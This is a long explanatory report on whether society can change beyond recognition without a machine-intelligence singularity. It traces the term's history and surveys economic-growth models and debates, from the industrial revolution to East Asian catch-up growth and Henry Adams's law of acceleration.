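# Rapid transformation of society without a singularity

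## What is meant by an unrecognisable society and by a singularity

In a rapid transformation of society without a singularity, work, homes, institutions and expectations change so much within a few decades that people from before the change could not find their way afterwards, but there is no runaway growth of machine intelligence. People disagree about whether this can happen. Some think it already has, in the industrial age. Others expect it to come from a general acceleration of social change or from machines taking over ordinary work, and still others think change will stay gradual. Sociologists, economic historians and growth theorists have as much to contribute to the question as people who write about artificial intelligence (AI). These writers do not all mean the same thing by "singularity", and the word was in use before it became associated with AI.

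### How the word came to mean superhuman minds

In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". These seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well defined, as 1/x does at zero. An essential singularity is one near which the function approaches neither a finite value nor infinity. Ulam may not have meant "essential" in this strict sense.

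Everything that later writers call von Neumann's idea of a singularity rests on this one sentence, a paraphrase that Ulam published after his friend's death. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about science, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The conversation was about technology in general and about how people live and what they care about. Ulam does not report him mentioning thinking machines, although von Neumann spent much of his later working life on electronic computers and a theory of automata, as Ulam relates in the same memoir.

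In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He expected the explosion to "transform society in an unimaginable way" (quoted on organism.earth), and he declined to guess what principles the later machines would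 work on.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's word "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, described "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought could come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy with evolution that change would then be fast. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this even faster would outpace people roughly as people outpace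 animals.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but remarked that von Neumann seemed to be "thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, superhumanity was the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. This condition, which he added to the older idea, separates a singularity from the changes this report covers.

The blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023) argues that the older idea, in which technology improves technology in ever shorter cycles until even near-term developments become unpredictable, is useful with or without superintelligence. But according to the post, "singularity" came to mean superhuman minds and then, after 2000, a future of people living as uploads in pleasant simulations, which is nearly the opposite of unpredictability. The author had tried "whitewater world", found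 it inadequate, and asked readers for a better term.

An earlier post, *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), objects to the term on other grounds, arguing that even a singularity in Vinge's sense need not involve a break in history. Language changed its speakers so thoroughly that their ancestors could not have understood a poem however long anyone spent explaining it, yet nobody could name the second at which language fit for Shakespeare arose. The post uses the image of a blind corner, which people cannot see round until they reach it. One commenter, Brian Atkins, replied that this would be a "slow Singularity", which may or may not occur and is different from what Vinge meant. He was probably right about Vinge, but it is still reasonable to want a name for a continuous passage into a world that earlier people could not have understood.

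### Three schools and a newer name

By 2007 "singularity" had gained enough meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can date new technologies with fair precision |
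| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict a mind cleverer than their own, so that future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

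Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both other schools. Under the event horizon, the forecast is impossible, and under the intelligence explosion, the trend would run much faster. He listed Vinge under the event horizon and Good under the intelligence explosion. Under accelerating change he listed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler, who wrote about the strain that rapid change puts on people. Von Neumann is not listed, though Ulam's sentence would also fit best under accelerating change. Of the three schools, only accelerating change has a core claim that could hold in a world that never builds a mind better than a human one.

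In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three senses of the term. In the loose sense, technology changes ever faster, with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The moderate sense, which he thought the core one, refers to the intelligence explosion Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, describes the term as inconsistently used and no longer much in favour among people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They tend to write of an "intelligence explosion" or a "takeoff" instead.

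Steve Newman, who works at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, avoids the word "singularity" and proposes the name "Unrecognizable Age" in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay on his blog, Second Thoughts. This age would depend on three developments. AI systems would do practically anything people can do, including work that calls for judgement and taste, at least as quickly and as well. Robots would come close to the same standard in physical tasks. Advances in materials and manufacturing would widen the range of things people can make while reducing damage to the environment. Newman puts a combination of this kind at the top of the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their impact. He thinks AI may cross the critical threshold of becoming more adaptable than humans in a matter of decades, and he discounts claims that it will revolutionise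 the world in the next few years.

The most useful part of the essay may be its list of assumptions that would stop being true. People assume that the economy is limited to the Earth's resources, that investors can add factories much faster than anyone can add workers, and that a skilled person takes years to train. They also assume that change can go no faster than people can retrain, and that most of what an economy makes must go to meeting people's needs. If all of these assumptions failed, society would be stranger than better gadgets alone could make it, because so much law, politics and personal planning depends on them.

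Newman's own illustration, however, does include a singularity. It ends with an asteroid full of self-reproducing robots, where research and development has multiplied a million-fold and the gains feed back into still faster progress, which is Good's explosion or something very close to it. The three pillars do not strictly require that ending. The name "Unrecognizable Age" therefore describes how different the world would be but not how it got there, so it can apply with or without a singularity.

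### Four questions in one word

These uses of "singularity" mix four questions: how much changes, how fast it changes, what drives the change, and whether people can still foresee and steer it. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). He noted that many writers combine several of these meanings, treating developments that may well happen together as if they had to happen together.

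His examples show that superhuman minds and accelerating change can occur separately. Suppose human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line and eventually overtakes it. Superhuman minds could then cause changes as large as any Vinge describes, although nothing has accelerated. Or suppose knowledge grows along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then very fast, then slowly again as discoverable facts run out. Sandberg counts the steep middle of this curve as another meaning of "singularity". A society passing through it could become unrecognisable without any superhuman minds.

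How well people can foresee the change also varies independently. The term "singularity" covers both the accelerating-change school, whose strong claim is that the future is more predictable than most people think, and the event-horizon school, whose strong claim is that it is wholly unpredictable. A society can also become unrecognisable through changes that people foresaw. A visitor from 1900 might be helpless in a modern city even though its residents saw most of the changes coming, a few years at a time.

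A society is unrecognisable only relative to a date. Its work, homes, institutions and expectations must differ so much from those of that date that people who lived then could not find their way in it. The change must also happen within decades, so that many who grew up under the old arrangements have to live under the new ones. The spread of farming over thousands of years was too slow to qualify in most places, however deeply it changed society. Almost anything can drive the change, including engines, medicine, new law, or broad automation, meaning machines that take over ordinary work across the whole economy. But if there is to be no singularity, the driver cannot be an intelligence explosion or any other transition led by greater-than-human minds. People may foresee the change badly throughout, but they and their institutions still make the decisions, and when forecasts fail, they fail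 for familiar reasons.

Excluding a singularity is harder in practice when AI itself does much of the work. Chalmers breaks the argument for a singularity into three steps, each leading to the next: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Someone can accept the first step and doubt the rest, or accept all three and expect long gaps between them. Chalmers allows "soon after" to mean "within decades" for each of the later steps, though he thinks years would not be an unreasonable guess for the move to superintelligence. If the steps are decades apart, a society could become unrecognisable before superintelligence arrives.

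A singularity could also be hard to tell apart, at first, from a transformation without one. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. A full-stack explosion would require new factories, which take time to build. In its early years it could look much like ordinary industrial automation, and people living through it might not know which they were in.

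### The arithmetic of growth

Economic output is an imperfect guide to whether life has become unrecognisable, but growth rates are the clearest way to describe the speed of change. If output grows at a steady yearly rate g, then after n years it is (1 + g)^n times what it was, so small differences in g compound into very large differences in output.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over 25 years |
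|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 35 years | 1.6-fold |
| 7% | about 10 years | 5.4-fold |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | about 700-fold |

Two per cent a year is ordinary growth for a rich country. The most successful poorer countries have sustained seven per cent for a generation by adopting techniques already in use elsewhere, which economists call catch-up growth. No large economy has sustained thirty per cent for that long. Writers on AI and growth call it explosive growth, their usual term for rates about ten times today's or more. All three rates are exponential because the percentage stays the same from year to year, so output can become enormous but is finite at every date.

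Growth is super-exponential when the percentage itself rises. The standard way to write this is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output, dY/dt is the speed at which it increases, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. With b equal to zero the rate is simply a, and growth is exponential. With b above zero the rate goes up as the economy gets bigger. Solving the equation gives

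Y(t) = Y(0) × (1 − b × g × t)^(−1/b)

where g is now the growth rate at the start. The bracket shrinks to zero when t reaches 1/(b × g), and at that moment output is infinite. For b = 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 2%, the moment comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years.

A quantity can become infinite by a particular date if its doubling times shrink fast enough. In this example the first doubling takes about 29 years. The growth rate is then higher, so the second takes about 21 years, the third 15 and the fourth 10, each about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many such intervals add up to exactly 100 years. Chalmers describes the same pattern in machines that design faster machines. If a doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time, and the designers run twice as fast after each doubling, then the doublings take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and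 the infinite series ends after four years.

| Years from the start | Growth rate at that point | Output with b = 0.5 | Output at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.7% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 4.4 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 5.9 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.1 |

An economist with noisy data from the first 25 years could easily mistake one path for the other. The date of the blow-up is also very sensitive to b, which nobody can measure precisely. The blow-up is 500 years away if b = 0.1 and 50 years away if b = 1.

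There are respectable reasons to think b might sometimes be positive. Sandberg describes a well-known model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Better technology raises output, but output per head stays at subsistence, so the whole gain goes into feeding more people, who have more ideas. Together, these assumptions make the increase in population proportional to its square, which is the equation above with b = 1. In another model Sandberg reviews, research uses capital as well as labour and builds on existing knowledge. If the combined effect of capital and past knowledge is strong enough, growth can run to infinity even with a fixed population.

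No real economy will reach infinite output, because matter and energy are finite. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time. Any exponential eventually outgrows that, so growth tied to physical resources must slow down. Knowledge may be less constrained, but physics limits how much information fits into a given space. Growth usually slows long before it reaches these limits. Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to more people, and world population fell below the accelerating curve in the 1970s as families had fewer children.

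Some growth theorists whom Sandberg quotes conclude that any model with a finite-time infinity is implausible and should be rejected. They also reject models in which knowledge starts from nothing at a definite date, which leaves only exact exponential growth (b = 0). Sandberg objects that this is too strict a test for a simple equation. A model can fit the present and near future well and still break down later, when some factor it left out begins to matter, so it can be useful even if the infinity is not real. He takes the infinite date as a warning that present arrangements cannot continue much past it and that some change of regime will come first. That change could be a new mode of growth, a levelling off or a collapse, and the equation does not determine which. He also describes a population model by Rein Taagepera in which the accelerating phase never reaches infinity, but the switch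 to another mode may still take very little time.

Whether b is above zero today is disputed. Newman's essay calls the growth of the world economy "hyper-exponential", and growth has sped up over the past two thousand years. A reader commented on the essay that the same data, plotted on a logarithmic scale, look like a series of straight lines, each a period of exponential growth, with the latest beginning around 1950. If the reader is right, b has been near zero since then, and the formula applies to the coming decades only if something raises b again.

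## The view that the industrial age was already such a period

Growth was slow for millennia, sped up over two centuries and has since held roughly steady, as one would expect if the great transformation were already over. The statistician Cosma Shalizi stated this view most boldly in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a half-page blog post. He wrote that the singularity has happened, that people call it the industrial revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but economic historians have taken it up, and he returned to it himself sixteen years later.

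### Six marks of a singularity

Shalizi's post lists six things people expect of a singularity and puts "Check" after each. He gives almost no evidence, though it is easy to supply for most of them.

He first lists technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses fail to extrapolate it far ahead. Thomas Malthus is a fair example. In 1798 he argued from past experience that population would grow as fast as the food supply allowed and keep most people poor, but over the following century British output grew much faster than the British population. The second item is a disorienting transformation of human life, extending to "our ecology, mentality and social organization", which is close to what this report means by an unrecognisable society. The third is the end of the old limits of space and time. By 1870 a telegraph message could go from London to Bombay and back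 at nearly the speed of light, as the economic historian Brad DeLong notes in a passage quoted by the blog Strange Loop Canon.

The "embrace of the fusion of humanity and machines" fits least well. Shalizi does not explain the phrase. He may mean factory workers who had to work at the pace of an engine, but the machines did not become part of their bodies or brains.

Shalizi's remaining two items are vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control, and their relentless expansion into more and more of the world. He identifies these systems as modern bureaucracies, public and private, and the "self-regulating market", a phrase the economic historian Karl Polanyi also used. He apologises for writing that they have a "drive" to expand, because they have no purposes and are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

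That remark concedes the point Vinge insisted on, since he held that there is no singularity without greater-than-human intelligence. A defender of Shalizi could reply that markets and bureaucracies coordinate far more information than any one person can hold, and that Vinge himself allowed that superhuman intelligence could arise from large networks together with their users. But Good's loop is still missing, because a market does not design a better market that then designs a better one in less time. People redesigned these institutions, usually over decades and often after something had gone badly wrong. Shalizi uses "singularity" for what this report calls an unrecognisable society.

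Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues the opposite, that history contains no true singularities. He grants that the Industrial Revolution broke the old ceilings on growth, but says it came in waves, stayed within political and resource limits, and eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. Much of the disagreement is over what "singularity" means. Makrehchi's test is whether people could still govern the change and Shalizi's is how far it remade their lives, so both could be right. However, a lot could happen before the change became governable. Shalizi's end date of 1918 is also the end of a war in which industrial states had killed millions of one another's citizens.

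### DeLong's two stages

In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) endorses Shalizi's claim. Before about 1800, he writes, the way an economy worked changed so little over a century that historians could treat it as a backdrop. Most people farmed, herded, spun, wove, dug and built with their hands. In the richest societies today, only a small and shrinking share of people do such work, and they mostly control machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain, do research and manage one another. He thinks the rhythm of work has become almost unrecognisable even in the oldest professions.

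He divides the change into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow. His growth rates come from a passage in his later book, *Slouching Towards Utopia*, which Strange Loop Canon quotes in a review. The rates are for humanity's "deployed technological capabilities", a narrower measure than total output because it excludes population growth. The last two columns below are calculated from his doubling times.

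| Period | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Growth over a 70-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1500 | 2,000 years | 0.03% | 1.02-fold |
| 1500–1770 | 500 years | 0.14% | 1.1-fold |
| 1770–1870 | 150 years | 0.46% | 1.4-fold |
| After 1870 | 35 years | 2% | 4-fold |

These rates make Shalizi's end date hard to defend, because they imply that capabilities rose about fourfold between 1770 and 1918 and another sixfold between 1918 and 2010. They also make it doubtful that the first stage transformed society within living memory. DeLong calls ordinary people's gains in that stage paltry, because population growth absorbed most of the extra output, and the typical person's standard of living in the global North scarcely doubled in 120 years. The stronger candidate is the period after 1870, when electricity, plumbing and the telephone reached most American homes.

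DeLong attributes the change of pace around 1870 to globalisation, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation, which all appeared at about that time. The reviewer at Strange Loop Canon doubts that there was a sudden change in 1870. Long-distance trade goes back to the Silk Road, organised science to the Royal Society in 1660, and the joint-stock company to the Dutch East India Company in 1602, so in the reviewer's view 1870 is just a convenient date for when many long trends came to fruition. This objection weakens DeLong's explanation more than his claim that the pace changed, because old trends can still combine to produce a sudden rise.

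The transformation was also far from universal. In 2013 DeLong estimated that at least a quarter of the world's people still led lives hard to distinguish from those of their pre-industrial ancestors, and that only a tenth lived in countries with an income per head above $20,000 a year.

### AI as a stage in a long industrial revolution

The political scientist Henry Farrell and Shalizi extended the argument to AI in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They write that the singularity "began two centuries ago" with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution". They compare AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which they call social technologies because these reorganise relations among people.

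All of these, in their account, work by "coarse-graining", which means summarising something complex by discarding most of the detail so that people can act on the rest. Prices and census categories both do this. Their most concrete example comes from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that distant buyers could trade it without inspecting it. The grades made a national market possible, but they also let grain elevator owners mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to organise against rules that looked merely technical.

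On this view, a large language model, trained on large amounts of text, is another coarse-graining, remarkable because people can question it in ordinary language. Farrell and Shalizi expect such models to ease some problems, worsen others and create new ones. For example, if senior Chinese officials use AI reports to monitor their subordinates, Farrell and Shalizi expect the subordinates to manipulate the documents the AI uses, much as they already manipulate growth statistics.

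In 2010 Shalizi held that the singularity was over by 1918, and he now holds that it is still going on, in stages. That is more consistent with DeLong's figures, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any large change could count as another stage. The comparison of large models with markets also has a limit, because a market cannot operate without people making decisions in it. The comparison holds if Farrell and Shalizi are right that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. People who expect an intelligence explosion reject that view, and the history of grain grading cannot settle the disagreement.

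### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar view of the past by looking at growth rates. He defines a singularity as an abrupt departure from earlier trends, followed by much faster change. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he counts at least two in human history, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry. Between them, the economy grew at a fairly steady exponential rate, which he calls a growth mode.

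He worked this out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), using 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He fitted the series in two ways. One simply adds four exponential curves together. The other, which he prefers, needs only three and combines each new mode with the old one by the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x and y are the outputs of the two modes and a determines how abruptly the faster one takes over. With a equal to 1 the formula is plain addition. A larger a gives a sharper switch, and an a close to zero gives a very slow one. The best fit for farming is 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it is 0.094, a long, gradual blending in which better farming released workers for factories and factories made better tools for farmers.

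| Mode | Doubling time in the 1998 paper's preferred model | Doubling time in the 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

The two figures for industry differ because, in the preferred model, the world is still halfway through the transition, so growth has not yet reached its full industrial speed.

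In the 2008 article, each new mode grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before, and Hanson concludes that if the next transition resembled the earlier ones, the world economy could come to double in between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and about three weeks. His shorter times are closer to those in the 1998 paper, where the preferred model starts from 6.3 years and yields between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The economy doubled about nine times under foraging and seven under farming, and had doubled about ten times under industry by 2008, so on that count a new mode was already overdue. Hanson also considers the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, which went through 16 doublings, and gets a date of about 2075 for the next mode.

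His estimates of the next doubling time have varied widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, he put it between one month and four years. In the abstract of the later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. He also complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine had made his opening too bold. He said he had written in his draft that another such break "may follow", but the magazine printed that he expected one.

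The method did reasonably well on one test. Given only the data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicts that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold growth. But the size and date of the next jump are estimated from only two earlier jumps, which give very little information about the range within which a third might fall. Hanson's proposed cause, machines that can replace most human labour, needs a separate argument.

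### One accelerating curve or a few steps

Others see the same history as a single curve that kept getting steeper, rather than a series of separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found that for most of history the growth rate of population was proportional to its level, as his model of people and ideas predicts. He also found that, among societies with no chance of technological contact, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a related equation to world output, allowing for random shocks that feed into later growth. He put the exponent, b in the growth equation given earlier, at about 0.55, which is enough for a blow-up at a finite date. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by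 his colleague Tom Davidson, the model implied a 50% chance that output would be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence for this curve. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he saw almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off transition fits at least as well.

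Garfinkel's main complaint is about the data. Nobody measured world output before about 1800. For most of its length, the output series that Hanson uses consists of figures DeLong derived from population estimates by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per head. The population estimates are not much more reliable. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for the years between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

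Small errors in such figures greatly change the estimated growth rate. If world population rose from 200 million in AD 1 to 450 million in 1500, it grew by 0.054% a year. If the true starting figure was 300 million, the rate was half that, 0.027%, and the apparent acceleration since prehistoric times may vanish. In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted that an error of this size is quite possible and that the figures for those fifteen centuries support neither side.

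Christiano still favoured the single curve. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson's sum of exponentials has an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best simple accelerating curve, but that comparison does not adjust for the extra parameters. Christiano added that growth after 1500, where the data are best, sped up through several stages rather than jumping from one steady rate to another. He thought people believe in separate revolutions largely because of historical folklore, which is no more reliable than the figures Garfinkel rejects.

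Roodman conceded more in his reply. When he fitted his model to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the estimate for 1820, so the real acceleration was sharper than a smooth curve would suggest. He found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. He also said the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to ordinary argument. But he thought the episodic view lacked a simple theory that produces the episodes. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1998) goes some way towards one. Its model economy passes through three distinct phases without any outside push, beginning with a long phase in which population growth uses up every gain in technology and income per head stays flat.

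Whether growth followed one curve or several steps matters more for the future than for the past. All sides agree that growth rose enormously around the Industrial Revolution, which is all Shalizi and DeLong need. The disagreement is about whether the rise was part of a pattern that will continue. Roodman points out that growth in steps does not guarantee a calm future. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last, a mode that doubles output in a day would give way to one that doubles it in about a quarter of an hour, and then to one that needs only about nine seconds, so the steps also lead to a singularity. Only Garfinkel's reading, in which the industrial transition was a single event with its own causes, gives no reason to expect another.

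### What steady growth since 1950 does to the argument

The most recent data are the best, and they fit the single curve poorly. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post based on DeLong's estimates, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 1. The right-hand column below shows how long each would have taken if the growth rate had stayed proportional to output, so that each doubling took half as long as the one before.

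| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Years if each took half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 | 500 |
| 1765 | 200 | 250 |
| 1860 | 100 | 125 |
| 1900 | 40 | 63 |
| 1940 | 40 | 31 |
| 1960 | 20 | 16 |
| 1975 | 15 | 8 |
| 1995 | 20 | 4 |
| Still under way when he wrote | more than 20 | 2 |

The match is impressive up to 1960 and fails completely after that, although the top rows rest on the shaky population figures. On a logarithmic scale, world output since 1950 is close to a straight line and bends slightly downwards. Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum that growth from 1950 to 2003 was "relatively steady" in the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures, and that no particular technology had much visible effect on them.

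This seems to favour Hanson, because a growth mode is supposed to look like a straight line, but his preferred model doesn't match actual growth either. In that model, industry draws level with the older mode in 2020, when growth should be midway between the two rates, at about 5.5% a year. Output would then double in under 13 years, and actual growth has been far slower. His sum of exponentials, in which industry has a steady doubling time of 15 years, comes closer but still predicts growth that is too fast.

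The usual explanation for the levelling-off is that Kremer's loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and this demographic change can together explain both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the constant growth of output per head in the leading economies over the last 150. He adds in his comments on Roodman that if new ideas keep getting harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population, so under such a theory it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that output could hardly double in much less than 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, unless machines can substitute for people. It leaves open whether the long accelerating trend or the short flat one is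 the better guide.

A steady growth rate since 1950 mostly supports the view that the industrial age was the transformation, because it suggests that the shift from one rate of growth to another has ended. Change can continue at a steady rate, since output per head growing at 2% a year still quadruples in a lifetime. But steady growth removes the easiest reason for expecting further acceleration, which was that growth had always been speeding up.

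### Was industrialisation too slow to count?

A society becomes unrecognisable in the sense used here only if the change happens within a few decades. On DeLong's figures, a British child born in 1770 who lived to be 70 would have seen technological capability rise by less than half. By then industrial towns had grown up and handloom weavers had lost their livelihoods, but most people's houses, tools and food would still have been familiar to their grandparents. The objection is sound for the first stage, taken as a national or world average.

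The objection that industrial change was too slow loses its force after 1870, when capability quadrupled in 70 years. Averages also hide how suddenly change could reach a particular place. When regions industrialise one after another, each in 30 years, the total rises smoothly for a century, although hardly anyone experiences the change as gradual. The industrial age is therefore better described as many rapid transformations, each in its own country or region, than as a single one. This is clearest in the countries that started late, which could adopt in a few decades what others had worked out over a century or more.

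In Japan, a new government took power in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor. Within ten years it had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, opened a railway and forbidden most samurai to wear their swords. Economic change took longer. Around seven in ten workers farmed in the 1870s, and more than four in ten still did in 1940. Over that period the share of people living in cities rose from perhaps one in eight to more than one in three, and output per head roughly quadrupled, although the early figures are scholars' reconstructions. Output per head therefore grew by about 2% a year, no faster than DeLong's rate for the world. A samurai's son would still have found the Tokyo of his old age hard to recognize, largely because of new laws, schools and occupations, which a growth rate does not measure.

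South Korea changed faster on every economic measure. Around 1960, about six workers in ten farmed and little more than a quarter of the population lived in towns. By 2000, about one worker in ten farmed, about four people in five lived in towns, and output per head had risen more than tenfold. In China, about seven workers in ten farmed in 1980 and about a fifth of the population was urban. By 2020, about a quarter of workers farmed and more than three-fifths of the population was urban. Official figures show output per head rising more than twentyfold over those years, though some independent estimates are much lower. Hundreds of millions of people who grew up in farming villages now live in cities that were small or did not exist when they were born.

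In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu, who studies trends in AI, cites East Asia's double-digit growth as a precedent. He argues that, given such episodes, very fast growth can't be treated as nearly impossible. Clancy accepts that they give very fast growth some chance, but points out that economists do not usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy, the cause that believers in AI-driven growth have in mind.

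Catch-up growth depends on other countries having developed first. A country that is far behind can buy machines whose design others have paid for, send students abroad, copy laws and standards that already work, and sell to customers who are already rich. It can also move workers from small farms into factories where each produces several times as much, but it can do this only once. These gains run out as the country approaches the leaders, and growth slows, as it did in Japan and South Korea. The Asian cases are therefore good evidence that people and institutions can absorb an enormous amount of change in 40 years, but poor evidence about how fast a country can grow when it has to invent each new technique itself. The United States has been in roughly that position for more than a century, and Clancy notes that its growth stayed at around 2% a year through electrification, the chemical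 revolution and the arrival of computers.

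## The view that faster social change alone can make a society unrecognisable

Many people who lived through America's long period of steady 2% growth felt that life was speeding up. Some historians and sociologists think they were right, and that the pace of change alone can make a society unrecognisable. They argue that people become disoriented when jobs, habits and institutions change faster than anyone can gain experience of them and pass it on. Machine intelligence has no special role in the argument, and most versions don't require faster economic growth either.

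### Henry Adams and the coal figures

The American historian Henry Adams wrote an early and influential version of this view in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He used coal to measure how fast society was moving, because people in the nineteenth century already judged progress by coal output. By his rough reckoning, the power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. He estimated that better engines drew three to four times as much power from each ton in 1900 as in 1840, so the tonnage itself rose only 16- to 21-fold, doubling about every 14 or 15 years.

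Henry Adams used ocean steamers to check his estimate that power use doubled every ten years. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for each earlier decade gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought close enough.

Something that doubles every ten years grows fast, but at a constant rate. To show acceleration, Adams needed slower doubling in earlier centuries, for which he had no data. He assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, applied the same rate back to 1400 to save trouble, and left statisticians to correct it. He was open about this, and began the chapter by warning that "images are not arguments".

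According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, Adams assumed until 1893 that the growth would reach a limit as coal ran short. Then he saw the dynamos at the Chicago World's Fair and began to anticipate "infinite costless energy within a generation". The discovery of radium strengthened this expectation. By 1904 he was predicting that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth.

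Ten more doublings would have multiplied the world's power about a thousandfold by 2000. World energy use rose roughly tenfold over the twentieth century, and more efficient engines explain only a small part of the difference. Adams's claim about education has held up better. Before he was six, he had seen four supposed impossibilities become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the daguerreotype. He thought the Americans of 1800 had been foolish to try to educate the Americans of 1900, and that his own generation would do even worse by the Americans of 2000. Another generation at the same pace, he wrote, would require "a new social mind". He meant that human minds would have to change to cope with new forces. He was unsure how it would end, and compared the possible outcomes to a comet that swings round the sun into a new path, a meteor that burns up, and a plant that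 reaches its full size.

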